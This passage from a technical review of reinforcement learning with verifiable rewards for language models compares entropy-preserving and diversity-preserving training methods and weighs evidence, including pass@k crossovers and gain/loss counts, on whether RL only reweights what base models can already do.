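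Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues proposed as more precise alternatives, follow from the covariance theorem. Both methods first calculate a score for each token in the batch:

$$c_i = \left(\log \pi(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi}\right)\left(A_i - \overline{A}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch. Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02 per cent of all tokens, from those with scores between 1 and 5, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, 0.2 per cent of them for a 7B model and 0.02 per cent for a 32B one, and penalises changes in their probabilities. The penalty compares the current policy with the one that generated the rollouts, not with the original reference model. It therefore has no effect until the policy has changed, and none at all in a run with one update per batch.

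Most confident tokens in correct answers score too low to be selected. If average token entropy is 0.3 nats, the average log-probability is −0.3, and even a token with probability 1 is only 0.3 above it. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so such a token scores at most 0.8, too low for Clip-Cov to select. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a wrong answer scores (−4.3) × (−0.58), or 2.5. Both methods therefore mainly stop the policy from suppressing rare tokens in wrong answers. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' finding that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the entropy-lowering covariance in wrong answers.

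Cui and colleagues compared the methods on seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight updates per batch:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. The accuracy gains were largest on the hardest tests. On AIME 2024, the 32B model's accuracy rose from 21.8 to 36.8 per cent. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more unused potential from pretraining, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two model sizes.

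These are all single-answer results, so they do not show whether the models could solve a wider range of problems with many attempts. The gain at 7B is also unreliable. In Yu and colleagues' runs, KL-Cov scored below GRPO on MATH500 at both sizes, and Clip-Cov at 7B eventually stopped producing final answers.

### Steering entropy towards a target

In 2026, researchers moved from fixed settings to controllers that react to the current batch's entropy. Petrenko and colleagues developed two such controllers, REPO and ADAPO, to keep entropy at its initial level.

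REPO changes the advantage of each token:

$$A_{\text{REPO}}(a) = A(a) - \beta\, L(a)$$

where L(a) is the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability in that context. A positive β favours tokens that are rarer than average. One version, REPO-D, has exactly the same expected gradient as an entropy bonus but needs only the probability of the sampled token, so it takes no extra memory.

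The version they tested, REPO-R, sets β to ζ times the size of the advantage, and its code uses the plain log-probability in place of L. With ζ at its maximum of 0.05, REPO-R raises the advantage of a token with a probability of 0.01 from 1.73 to 2.13 in a correct answer, and reduces its penalty from −0.58 to −0.45 in a wrong one. Tokens with probabilities near 1 are almost unaffected. After each batch, the controller doubles ζ if entropy is below target and halves it if above. If ζ becomes small enough, its sign flips and the method starts lowering entropy.

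ADAPO applies the same idea to clipping. It starts with DAPO's limits, raises the upper margin by 5 per cent when entropy is too low, and lowers it by 5 per cent when entropy is too high. It keeps the margin between 0.20 and 0.32.

The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that Qwen3 models completed, averaged over three runs. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of tokens. All the methods except RLOO reuse rollouts.

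| Training | 8B, normal tasks | 8B, hard tasks | 32B, normal tasks | 32B, hard tasks | 32B entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% | 21% | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO, adaptive entropy bonus | 48% | 26% | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R | 49% | 25% | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | 51% | 28% | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 53% | 30% | 78% | 58% | +102% |
| GSPO | 56% | 32% | 69% | 51% | −14% |
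| RLOO | 53% | 32% | 77% | 61% | −36% |

Every remedy improved on GRPO. The traditional entropy bonus did about as well as REPO-R at 8B once a controller set its coefficient, so much of its poor reputation may come from keeping the coefficient fixed. At 32B, ADAPO missed its target by a wide margin, with entropy doubling, but it did better than DAPO, whose entropy quadrupled.

Preserving more entropy did not always improve results. RLOO lost over a third of its entropy at 32B and still achieved the best average on hard tasks. It also produced the checkpoint that set the AppWorld record at the time, with 79 per cent on normal tasks and 71 per cent on hard ones. Training only on fresh rollouts may therefore be at least as good a remedy as controlling entropy directly. However, it slows large training systems because generation and training have to wait for each other, which is the main practical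 reason to use REPO and ADAPO instead.

The remedies did not help on competition mathematics. With the 8B model, every method scored between 43 and 47 per cent on AIME 2024. With the 32B model, GRPO scored 51 per cent, REPO-R 49, ADAPO 46 and DAPO 43, so methods with higher entropy had lower accuracy. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had already trained heavily on such problems, leaving little to discover. They also found that a model that kept its entropy on one task learned a second one better, which is more direct evidence of preserved exploration than a higher score on the first task.

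### Rebalancing the correct answers

None of these methods distinguishes a new strategy from a new phrase. Lochab and colleagues' uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO) instead aims to make all correct answers equally likely. Its objective is

$$J_{\text{UCPO}} = \log Z - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, q)$$

where Z is the probability of a correct answer, q is the policy's distribution over correct answers, u is the uniform distribution over them, and τ sets the strength of the second term. In practice, Lochab and colleagues keep the total advantage of a group's correct rollouts unchanged and redistribute it. For n correct rollouts with a GRPO advantage of A₊, rollout i receives

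$$A_i = nA_+\left[\frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}\right]$$

where q̂ᵢ is the rollout's share of the correct rollouts' combined probability. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, so that A₊ is 1.73, and one is nine times as probable as the other. With τ at 0.2, the common answer's advantage falls to 1.45 and the rare one's rises to 2.01.

This formula uses the probability of an exact text, not of a strategy. Long answers can easily differ in probability by a factor of thousands, so nearly all the redistributed advantage may go to the least probable correct text. That text could use a rare method, or it could be a long-winded version of the usual one. The small τ limits the damage, which may be one reason results got worse when Lochab and colleagues raised τ to 0.5.

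Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. Substituting the scaled rewards into their equation for how two outcomes drift apart gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (R_i - R_j) - S\,(p_i - p_j)$$

where S is the sum of the original rewards over all possible outcomes. If two outcomes earn the same reward, the more common one now loses ground. In the example with correct answers A and B at 60 and 10 per cent, ordinary policy gradient widens the gap at a rate of 0.15, while scaled rewards close it at a rate of 1.0. The process settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. This works well for rewards of 0 and 1 but is less attractive with partial credit, since an answer worth half marks would remain half as common as a perfect one.

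Both methods depend on what counts as a separate answer. If an outcome is the final number in a mathematics problem, inverse probability scaling cannot distinguish between two ways of reaching the same number. Both methods also depend on the current rollouts, so neither can reward a solution too rare to appear in them.

### Training for pass@k

Another approach is to optimise pass@k directly. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The derivative of this with respect to p is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, compared with 1 for ordinary accuracy. With k = 8, training therefore gives a problem 5.6 times the usual weight when p is 5 per cent and 0.06 times when p is 50 per cent.

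To turn pass@k into advantages, one can give every subset of k rollouts a reward of 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise. A rollout's advantage is the average reward of the subsets that include it, minus the average over all subsets. With eight rollouts, two of them correct, and k = 4, each correct rollout gets +0.21 and each wrong one −0.07. Subtracting the mean from the plain rewards would give +0.75 and −0.25. The ratio is the same, so pass@k training changes only how much each prompt counts and cannot favour one correct answer to a prompt over another. If five of the eight rollouts are correct, every subset of four contains a success, so all advantages are zero and the policy stops improving on that prompt. Pass@k training should therefore improve coverage of hard problems but reduce accuracy on easier ones.

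Lochab and colleagues compared these methods on five mathematics benchmarks, using three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the change relative to GRPO in percentage points. "Entropy in advantage" increases the advantage at uncertain tokens, and F-GRPO gives less weight to prompts that the policy usually solves.

| Method | R1-Distill 1.5B, pass@1 | pass@64 | R1-Distill 7B, pass@1 | pass@64 | Qwen2.5 7B, pass@1 | pass@64 |
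|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +2.1 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| KL-Cov | −0.6 | −0.8 | +1.4 | +2.0 | −2.4 | +1.9 |
| Entropy in advantage | −1.6 | +0.7 | −1.0 | +3.4 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Pass@k training | −6.7 | +3.1 | −4.7 | +0.2 | −5.3 | +2.8 |
| F-GRPO | −2.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +1.5 | −2.3 | +3.2 |
| UCPO | −2.0 | +3.5 | +0.2 | +3.6 | −0.1 | +4.8 |

Pass@k training lowered pass@1 by about five to seven points, as expected from its weighting. UCPO had the highest pass@64 for all three models and lowered pass@1 by two points or less.

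These margins are uncertain. Lochab and colleagues drew exactly 64 answers per problem, so pass@64 is a noisy yes-or-no result for each one, and a single AIME problem is worth more than three points. They also list one gradient update per step. If that applied to the KL-Cov runs, the penalty had no effect, and KL-Cov's differences from GRPO of up to 2.4 points are mostly chance. UCPO's gains in pass@64 are only slightly larger than that.

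Lochab and colleagues tested whether the correct answers differed by measuring the share of formulas in each one that appeared in no other correct answer to the same problem. The average was 18.2 per cent for GRPO, 15.4 for the entropy bonus, 17.4 for KL-Cov and 21.5 for UCPO. By this measure, higher token entropy did not make correct solutions more varied. However, the measure tends to fall as a model produces more correct answers, because each formula then has more chances to recur.

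A small simulation with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, gives a cleaner result because the full distribution is visible. GRPO came to favour one correct output even when all three started out equally likely, and which one it favoured depended on chance. An entropy bonus kept the three balanced but left some probability on wrong outputs. UCPO kept them balanced with almost no errors.

### Counting solutions on ModeBench

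The formula count is only a rough guide to strategies. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the problem with tasks for which a program can tell which solution the model has found. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task:

| Task | What the model must produce | When two answers count as different |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for a network's remaining nodes, with no two neighbours alike | The colourings differ |
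| Countdown | A sum that reaches a target from given numbers | The calculations differ in more than the order of terms |
| Python | A one-line function that returns a divisor for each of four numbers | The functions return different divisors |
| MathIR | A sequence of operations that solves an equation | The intermediate equations differ |
| PantryPlan | Ingredients that meet nutritional limits | The sets of ingredients differ |

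Each kind has 384 training problems and 128 test problems at each difficulty level. The main measure of variety is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions:

$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. It is 0 if all correct answers are the same and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two solutions. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't rise just because a model becomes more accurate.

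d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms, repeating each run with five random seeds. The algorithms were GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, which differ only in how they scale each prompt's advantages. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL divides by the success rate, which gives rare successes more weight. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. The worst loss was in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, but after Dr. GRPO it did so for as few as 22.

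Much larger models also vary little. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 of the harder colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but 95 per cent of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. On Python problems with hundreds of valid solutions, about 500 attempts produced only one to four of them. Across seven frontier models, correctness averaged 99 per cent and PCMD averaged 0.23. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57, but it solved only 27 per cent of its problems. Without earlier checkpoints, nobody can tell how much of the frontier models' uniformity comes from RL, but the uniformity does show that taking more samples is a poor substitute for preserving variety during training.

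### Replaying each solution

The remedy that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose is to store the first correct example of each solution that the policy finds for a training problem, up to 16 per problem. At every update, the algorithm takes the stored solutions for one problem and adds a supervised loss:

$$L_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal B}\frac{\log \pi_\theta(e_c \mid x)}{|e_c|}$$

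𝓑 is the set of stored solutions for problem x, e_c is the example of solution c, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. Replay does not change the rewards or advantages for new rollouts. It weights each stored solution equally, however often the policy produces it, so the target is in effect a uniform distribution over known solutions. UCPO has a similar target but can use only answers in the current batch, whereas replay keeps training the policy on a solution even after it disappears from the rollouts.

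The table shows what replay added after eight passes through the training problems, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Added to Dr. GRPO: pass@8 (points) | PCMD | Added to MaxRL: pass@8 (points) | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 | +0.29 | +30.7 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 | +0.27 | +13.3 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 | +0.13 | +15.4 | +0.09 |

Replay restored much more variety in some tasks than in others. With the 0.5B model and Dr. GRPO, it raised PCMD from 0.003 to 0.711 in graph colouring and from 0.017 to 0.538 in Countdown, but only from 0 to 0.111 in Python and from 0 to 0.018 in MathIR. At a PCMD of 0.111, almost nine out of ten pairs of correct answers still use the same solution.

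When d'Aliberti and colleagues weighted stored solutions by how often the policy produced them instead of equally, the 0.5B model found 0.32 fewer additional solutions per problem in eight attempts, with no clear difference in pass@8. Replay did better on average than every other method they tested at that size, including UCPO. However, they did not tune the other methods for ModeBench, and some of those methods did well on individual tasks. For example, GAPO, which gives larger rewards to solutions that are rare within a group, raised PCMD by 0.65 on PantryPlan.

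A strong KL penalty sometimes beat replay too. On PantryPlan, where the original model's outputs were already varied, a penalty with β = 0.3 gave a PCMD of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay, and a slightly higher pass@8. On MathIR, the same penalty gave a pass@8 of 21 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for replay. The penalty works best when the reference model is reasonably competent and produces varied outputs, whereas replay can also preserve solutions that the policy discovers during training.

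Replay's large gains in pass@8 partly reflect a weak baseline. With Dr. GRPO on the 0.5B model, only 1.5 per cent of Python groups and 14 per cent of colouring groups contained both right and wrong answers, so most updates had no learning signal. Replay provides a signal even then. d'Aliberti and colleagues also looked at six comparisons in which the baseline had reasonable signal, and there replay still raised pass@8 by 25 points and PCMD by 0.14. In graph colouring, where they tuned the baseline for accuracy, replay's advantage in PCMD was 0.71.

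### Beyond small models and short answers

Replay's gains are more modest on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where verifiers check only the final answer and replay can therefore store just one solution per problem. On AMC23, pass@32 was 87.5 per cent before RL, 76.7 after Dr. GRPO and 85.0 with replay. On OlympiadBench, the figures were 62.8, 54.6 and 62.0 per cent. Average accuracy per answer also rose with replay, from 26 to 34 per cent on AMC23 and from 20 to 23 per cent on OlympiadBench. But MaxRL without replay also reached 85.0 per cent on AMC23, and adding replay to it changed little. When the verifier cannot distinguish between solutions, a better weighting of prompts may achieve most of what replay does.

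d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on four ModeBench tasks, with one run per method. Average pass@8 was 45 per cent with MaxRL and 79 per cent with replay added. Much of the difference came from MathIR, where the MaxRL run peaked at 37 per cent and then fell to zero while the replay run reached 74. On PantryPlan, the two finished within two points of each other. On human-written programming problems, replay raised the share of correct rollouts during training by only 1.4 percentage points.

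The evidence on scale is mixed. Cui and colleagues' token-level methods helped a 32B model more than a 7B one, but replay's effect on PCMD was smaller at 3B than at 0.5B. Answers in the ModeBench training runs were also short, with a limit of 8 tokens for PantryPlan and 192 for graph colouring. A long reasoning trace can mix several methods, and a program cannot easily decide which one it represents. To use replay on such traces, developers would need a judge model to identify solutions, and replay could preserve only solutions the policy had already produced.

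## What is the evidence that RL only reweights what the base model could do?

The claim that RL only reweights a base model's behaviour has three versions. The weakest is that RL cannot produce an answer that has zero probability under the base model. This is true of the KL-regularised optimum, which rescales the reference model's probabilities, but it rules out no answers in practice because a softmax gives every answer some probability. The no-discovery claim is that the base model would also produce anything RL finds, given a feasible number of samples. The shrinkage claim is that RL reduces what a model can find in that many samples.

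Pass@k tests the two stronger claims differently. If two models each make n attempts at m problems, the difference between their scores at k = n is

$$\text{pass@}n_{\text{RL}} - \text{pass@}n_{\text{base}} = \frac{\text{gained} - \text{lost}}{m}$$

where "gained" counts the problems that only the RL model solved and "lost" counts those that only the base model solved. The shrinkage claim predicts more losses than gains, while the no-discovery claim predicts no gains at all. A fall in pass@k therefore supports shrinkage but could hide many discoveries.

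### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplied the central evidence for both claims. They compared RL models with the models from which training had started. For mathematics and programming they used RL models that other developers had published, and for visual reasoning they trained one themselves:

| Area | Starting models | Tests |
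|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all purely pretrained | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC23 |
| Programming | An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | MathVista, MathVision |

The experiments used a sampling temperature of 0.6, a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer in most tests, and no worked examples in the prompts. The mathematics tests used between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem. With one sample per problem (k = 1), the RL models were ahead in all three areas, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

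Yue and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, which may have exaggerated the effect. This setting samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. At any position where one token has at least that much, the sampler always picks it. RL models tend to have more of these positions, so the setting probably removes more of the remaining variety from them than from base models.

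In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH:

| Checkpoint | Training problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
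| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent. On held-out problems, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

These results support shrinkage during long training, but they don't show that RL always causes it. At step 150, accuracy on MATH500 had more than doubled and pass@256 was slightly above the base model's. The same was true of all six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, and one of them, Reinforce++, also beat the base model's pass@256 on both sets of Omni-MATH problems. The margins were about a point or less, but these results conflict with the paper's statement that base models consistently score higher at large k.

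### Did the base model already have the solutions?

To test more directly whether RL lets a model solve new problems, Yue and colleagues listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23. On a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the instruction-tuned starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, one of which the starting model had not solved.

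They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives the tokens in a text high probabilities on average. For two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from each model and found that the base model's perplexities for the RL model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for its own answers. They conclude that the RL model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model. This evidence is weak because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens, so one decisive and very unlikely step hardly changes it. In a 1,000-token answer where every token has a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. If one of those tokens instead has a probability of one in a million, the whole answer becomes 800,000 times less likely, but the perplexity rises only to 1.27.

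A base model might also score on pass@k by guessing the right answer, an objection the next section takes up. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and four of six for the RL model. In this small sample, the base model therefore solved most of these problems by sound reasoning at least once.

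### Entropy, penalties and supervised training

Lower entropy explains only part of the coverage lost during RL. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. On AMC23 this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised entropy from 0.22 to about 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, even with entropy matched. This is plausible because a higher temperature flattens every token distribution and doesn't specifically favour the methods that training suppressed.

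A KL penalty with a coefficient of only 0.001 made pass@128 much lower. Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 raised pass@128, but it remained below the base model's. Yue and colleagues stopped the 32-rollout run after 220 steps, before it had converged, so its higher pass@128 may be partly due to shorter training.

Distillation had the opposite effect from RL. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a stronger model's reasoning, beat its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. This shows that a model of this size can gain coverage, but the distilled and RL models also differed in their training data.

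In a better-controlled comparison, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025, *The Invisible Leash?*) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either supervised finetuning or DAPO, then drew 256 samples per test problem. Summing their counts over six benchmarks (1,547 problems) shows that supervised finetuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. Supervised finetuning also had worked solutions to train on, which RL does not use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the RL update. It does show that a net loss was not inevitable with this model and these problems.

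### Counting gains and losses separately

Wu and colleagues replace the idea of nonzero probability with what they call empirical support:

$$\text{supp}_\varepsilon(q) = \{\,y \in \mathcal{C} : q(y \mid x) > \varepsilon\,\}$$

𝒞 is the set of correct completions for prompt x, q is the model's distribution, and ε is a probability threshold below which a completion is unlikely to appear in the available samples. The paper counts all reasoning that leads to the same verified outcome as one solution, so it does not register a loss when a model stops using one of two methods. It estimates support from up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles.

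| RL model | Found by both | Gained | Lost | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some of both are due to chance. If two identical models each solve a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, and each makes 4,096 attempts, there is nearly a 50 per cent chance that only one of them will solve it. Chance produces as many gains as losses on average, so the imbalance is the evidence for shrinkage. By a rough calculation, the imbalance is too large to be chance for ProRL, both AceReason models and Skywork, but not for Phi-4 or OLMo 2. The losses are modest. ProRL lost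 7 per cent of the solutions its starting model had found, and the two 14B models lost about 1 per cent.

The gains are evidence against the claim, taken literally, that RL discovers nothing new, though Wu and colleagues argue that most of them come from recombining skills the starting model already had or correcting its answer format. OLMo 2 gained far more relative to its size than the other models did, so discoveries may not be so rare in every model family.

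Wu and colleagues also measured answer entropy, which is computed from how often each final answer occurs among 32 samples. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| RL model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
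| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |

In the first two models, token entropy rose while the final answers became more uniform. A developer who watched only token entropy would have concluded that the model was exploring more. Wu and colleagues interpret the fall in answer entropy as a loss of diversity, but these problems usually have a single correct answer, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will tend to have lower answer entropy even if it keeps every method it knew.

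### Rewards that carry no information

If RL mainly brings out existing abilities, it might work even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and randomly gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points.

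Shao and colleagues link these gains to "code reasoning", in which the model writes Python as part of its solution but cannot run it. Before RL, 65 per cent of answers used code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. With random rewards, the share using code rose to over 90 per cent. This shift explains only part of the improvement, because if every answer used code and the success rates stayed the same, accuracy would rise from 49.4 to 60.9 per cent, about half of the observed gain.

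Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes three competing explanations for the Qwen results. Clipping may amplify habits the model already favours, as described earlier. The model may also have seen the test problems in training, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6 per cent of MATH500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Or random rewards may harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers to reinforce.

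Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, showed that none of these is a complete explanation. They trained checkpoints from different stages of OLMo 2's pretraining on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model cannot have memorised. Random rewards had little effect until mid-training, the later stage that uses more curated, task-focused data. To separate the effect of the model from that of its rollouts, they then trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Results varied widely between runs, and the largest gains, such as a rise from 13.5 to 80 per cent, come from the best of 16 runs. Picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers, so the averages better show what random rewards do by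 themselves.

Accuracy can rise a lot under random rewards, so a large gain doesn't necessarily mean that the reward taught the model anything about mathematics. This doesn't show that correct rewards teach nothing more, and these accuracy gains don't test either no-discovery or shrinkage.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models on known data, so they could trace what RL amplifies. The data contained maths solutions in three recognisable formats, two in code and one in prose. During RL on GSM8K, a 150-million-parameter model settled on one format within the first pass through the problems. Its pass@64 eventually declined with a KL coefficient of 0.001, but a coefficient of 0.01 preserved some prose solutions and kept pass@64 stable.

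RL did not always favour the most common or most accurate format. In one run, the model switched to a format that made up only 28 per cent of its answers before RL. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other code format in the pretraining data, the model settled on that format instead, although it was less accurate, and overall accuracy fell. These results are direct evidence of reweighting, but the experiment tracked only three known formats, so it could not have detected a new method.

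*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improved arithmetic by changing the model's output distribution, while its internal representations of reasoning errors stayed much the same.

### Does accuracy have to cost coverage?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, RL only reweights what the base model could do. In Liu's model, a policy chooses among strategies with the same probabilities for every problem. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any gain in average accuracy must make the policy less likely to solve at least one problem.

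Suppose 60 problems can be solved only with algebra and 40 only with geometry, and the policy uses each method half the time. Accuracy is 50 per cent and pass@10 is 99.9 per cent. If RL makes the policy use algebra 90 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 58 per cent, but pass@10 falls to 86 per cent.

The result depends on all problems sharing one mix. A language model reads the problem and can learn to use geometry on geometry problems, which would improve both figures. Liu proves that if each problem has its own independent policy and training follows the exact gradient, no problem gets harder. Real models fall between a shared mix and independent policies, so the theorem explains how shrinkage can happen but does not establish that RL cannot extend what a model can do.

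Chen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), attribute the loss of diversity to the choice of training problems. If one of eight rollouts on a problem is correct, pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100 per cent. More training on it cannot improve pass@256, but still narrows the policy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the data. Over the last 15 passes, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

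They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. When they updated the policy only on problems with no correct rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These results support the claim that the standard recipe shrinks the set of problems a model can solve, but count against the claim that RL makes no new problems solvable at 256 samples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise attribute the limit to a lack of reward on problems the model never solves, not to RL itself.

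### Which crossovers are real?

Reported crossovers often rest on small differences. In *What Broke & Why*, RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent, a drop that would equal one problem on a 30-problem test.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, developed a statistical test for crossovers. Yang computes the difference between the two models on each problem and averages it at every k, then randomly reweights the problems thousands of times to estimate how much the entire curve could vary by chance. This gives a band that should contain the whole true curve 95 per cent of the time. Separate error bars at each k are not enough, because a crossover is a claim about the whole curve and neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples. Yang certifies a crossover only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero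 at a larger one.

Yang applied the test to nine public RL models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one, the 7B Qwen model from the SimpleRL-Zoo collection, passed. It passed narrowly, and failed after correction for multiple tests. The nine also included the three other SimpleRL-Zoo mathematics models that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves for all four SimpleRL-Zoo models crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74.

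The token limit also affects whether a crossover appears. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B's base model ran out of tokens in 31 per cent of its answers, compared with 12 per cent for DeepScaleR itself. The verifier marks truncated answers as wrong, so the limit lowers the base model's score more than DeepScaleR's. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossover at 8,000 tokens, a visible but uncertain one at 16,000, and a certified one at 32,000.

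Yang then tested four models at 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. The table also includes three of the SimpleRL-Zoo models, which Yang tested at 8,000 tokens on a different set of 1,000 problems.

| RL model | Difference at k = 1 (points) | Difference at k = 128 | Certified crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
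| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |
| SimpleRL, Qwen2.5-7B | +14.5 | −2.5 | Only before correction |
| SimpleRL, Qwen2.5-14B | +14.3 | −1.7 | No |
| SimpleRL, Qwen2.5-32B | +14.8 | −2.1 | No |

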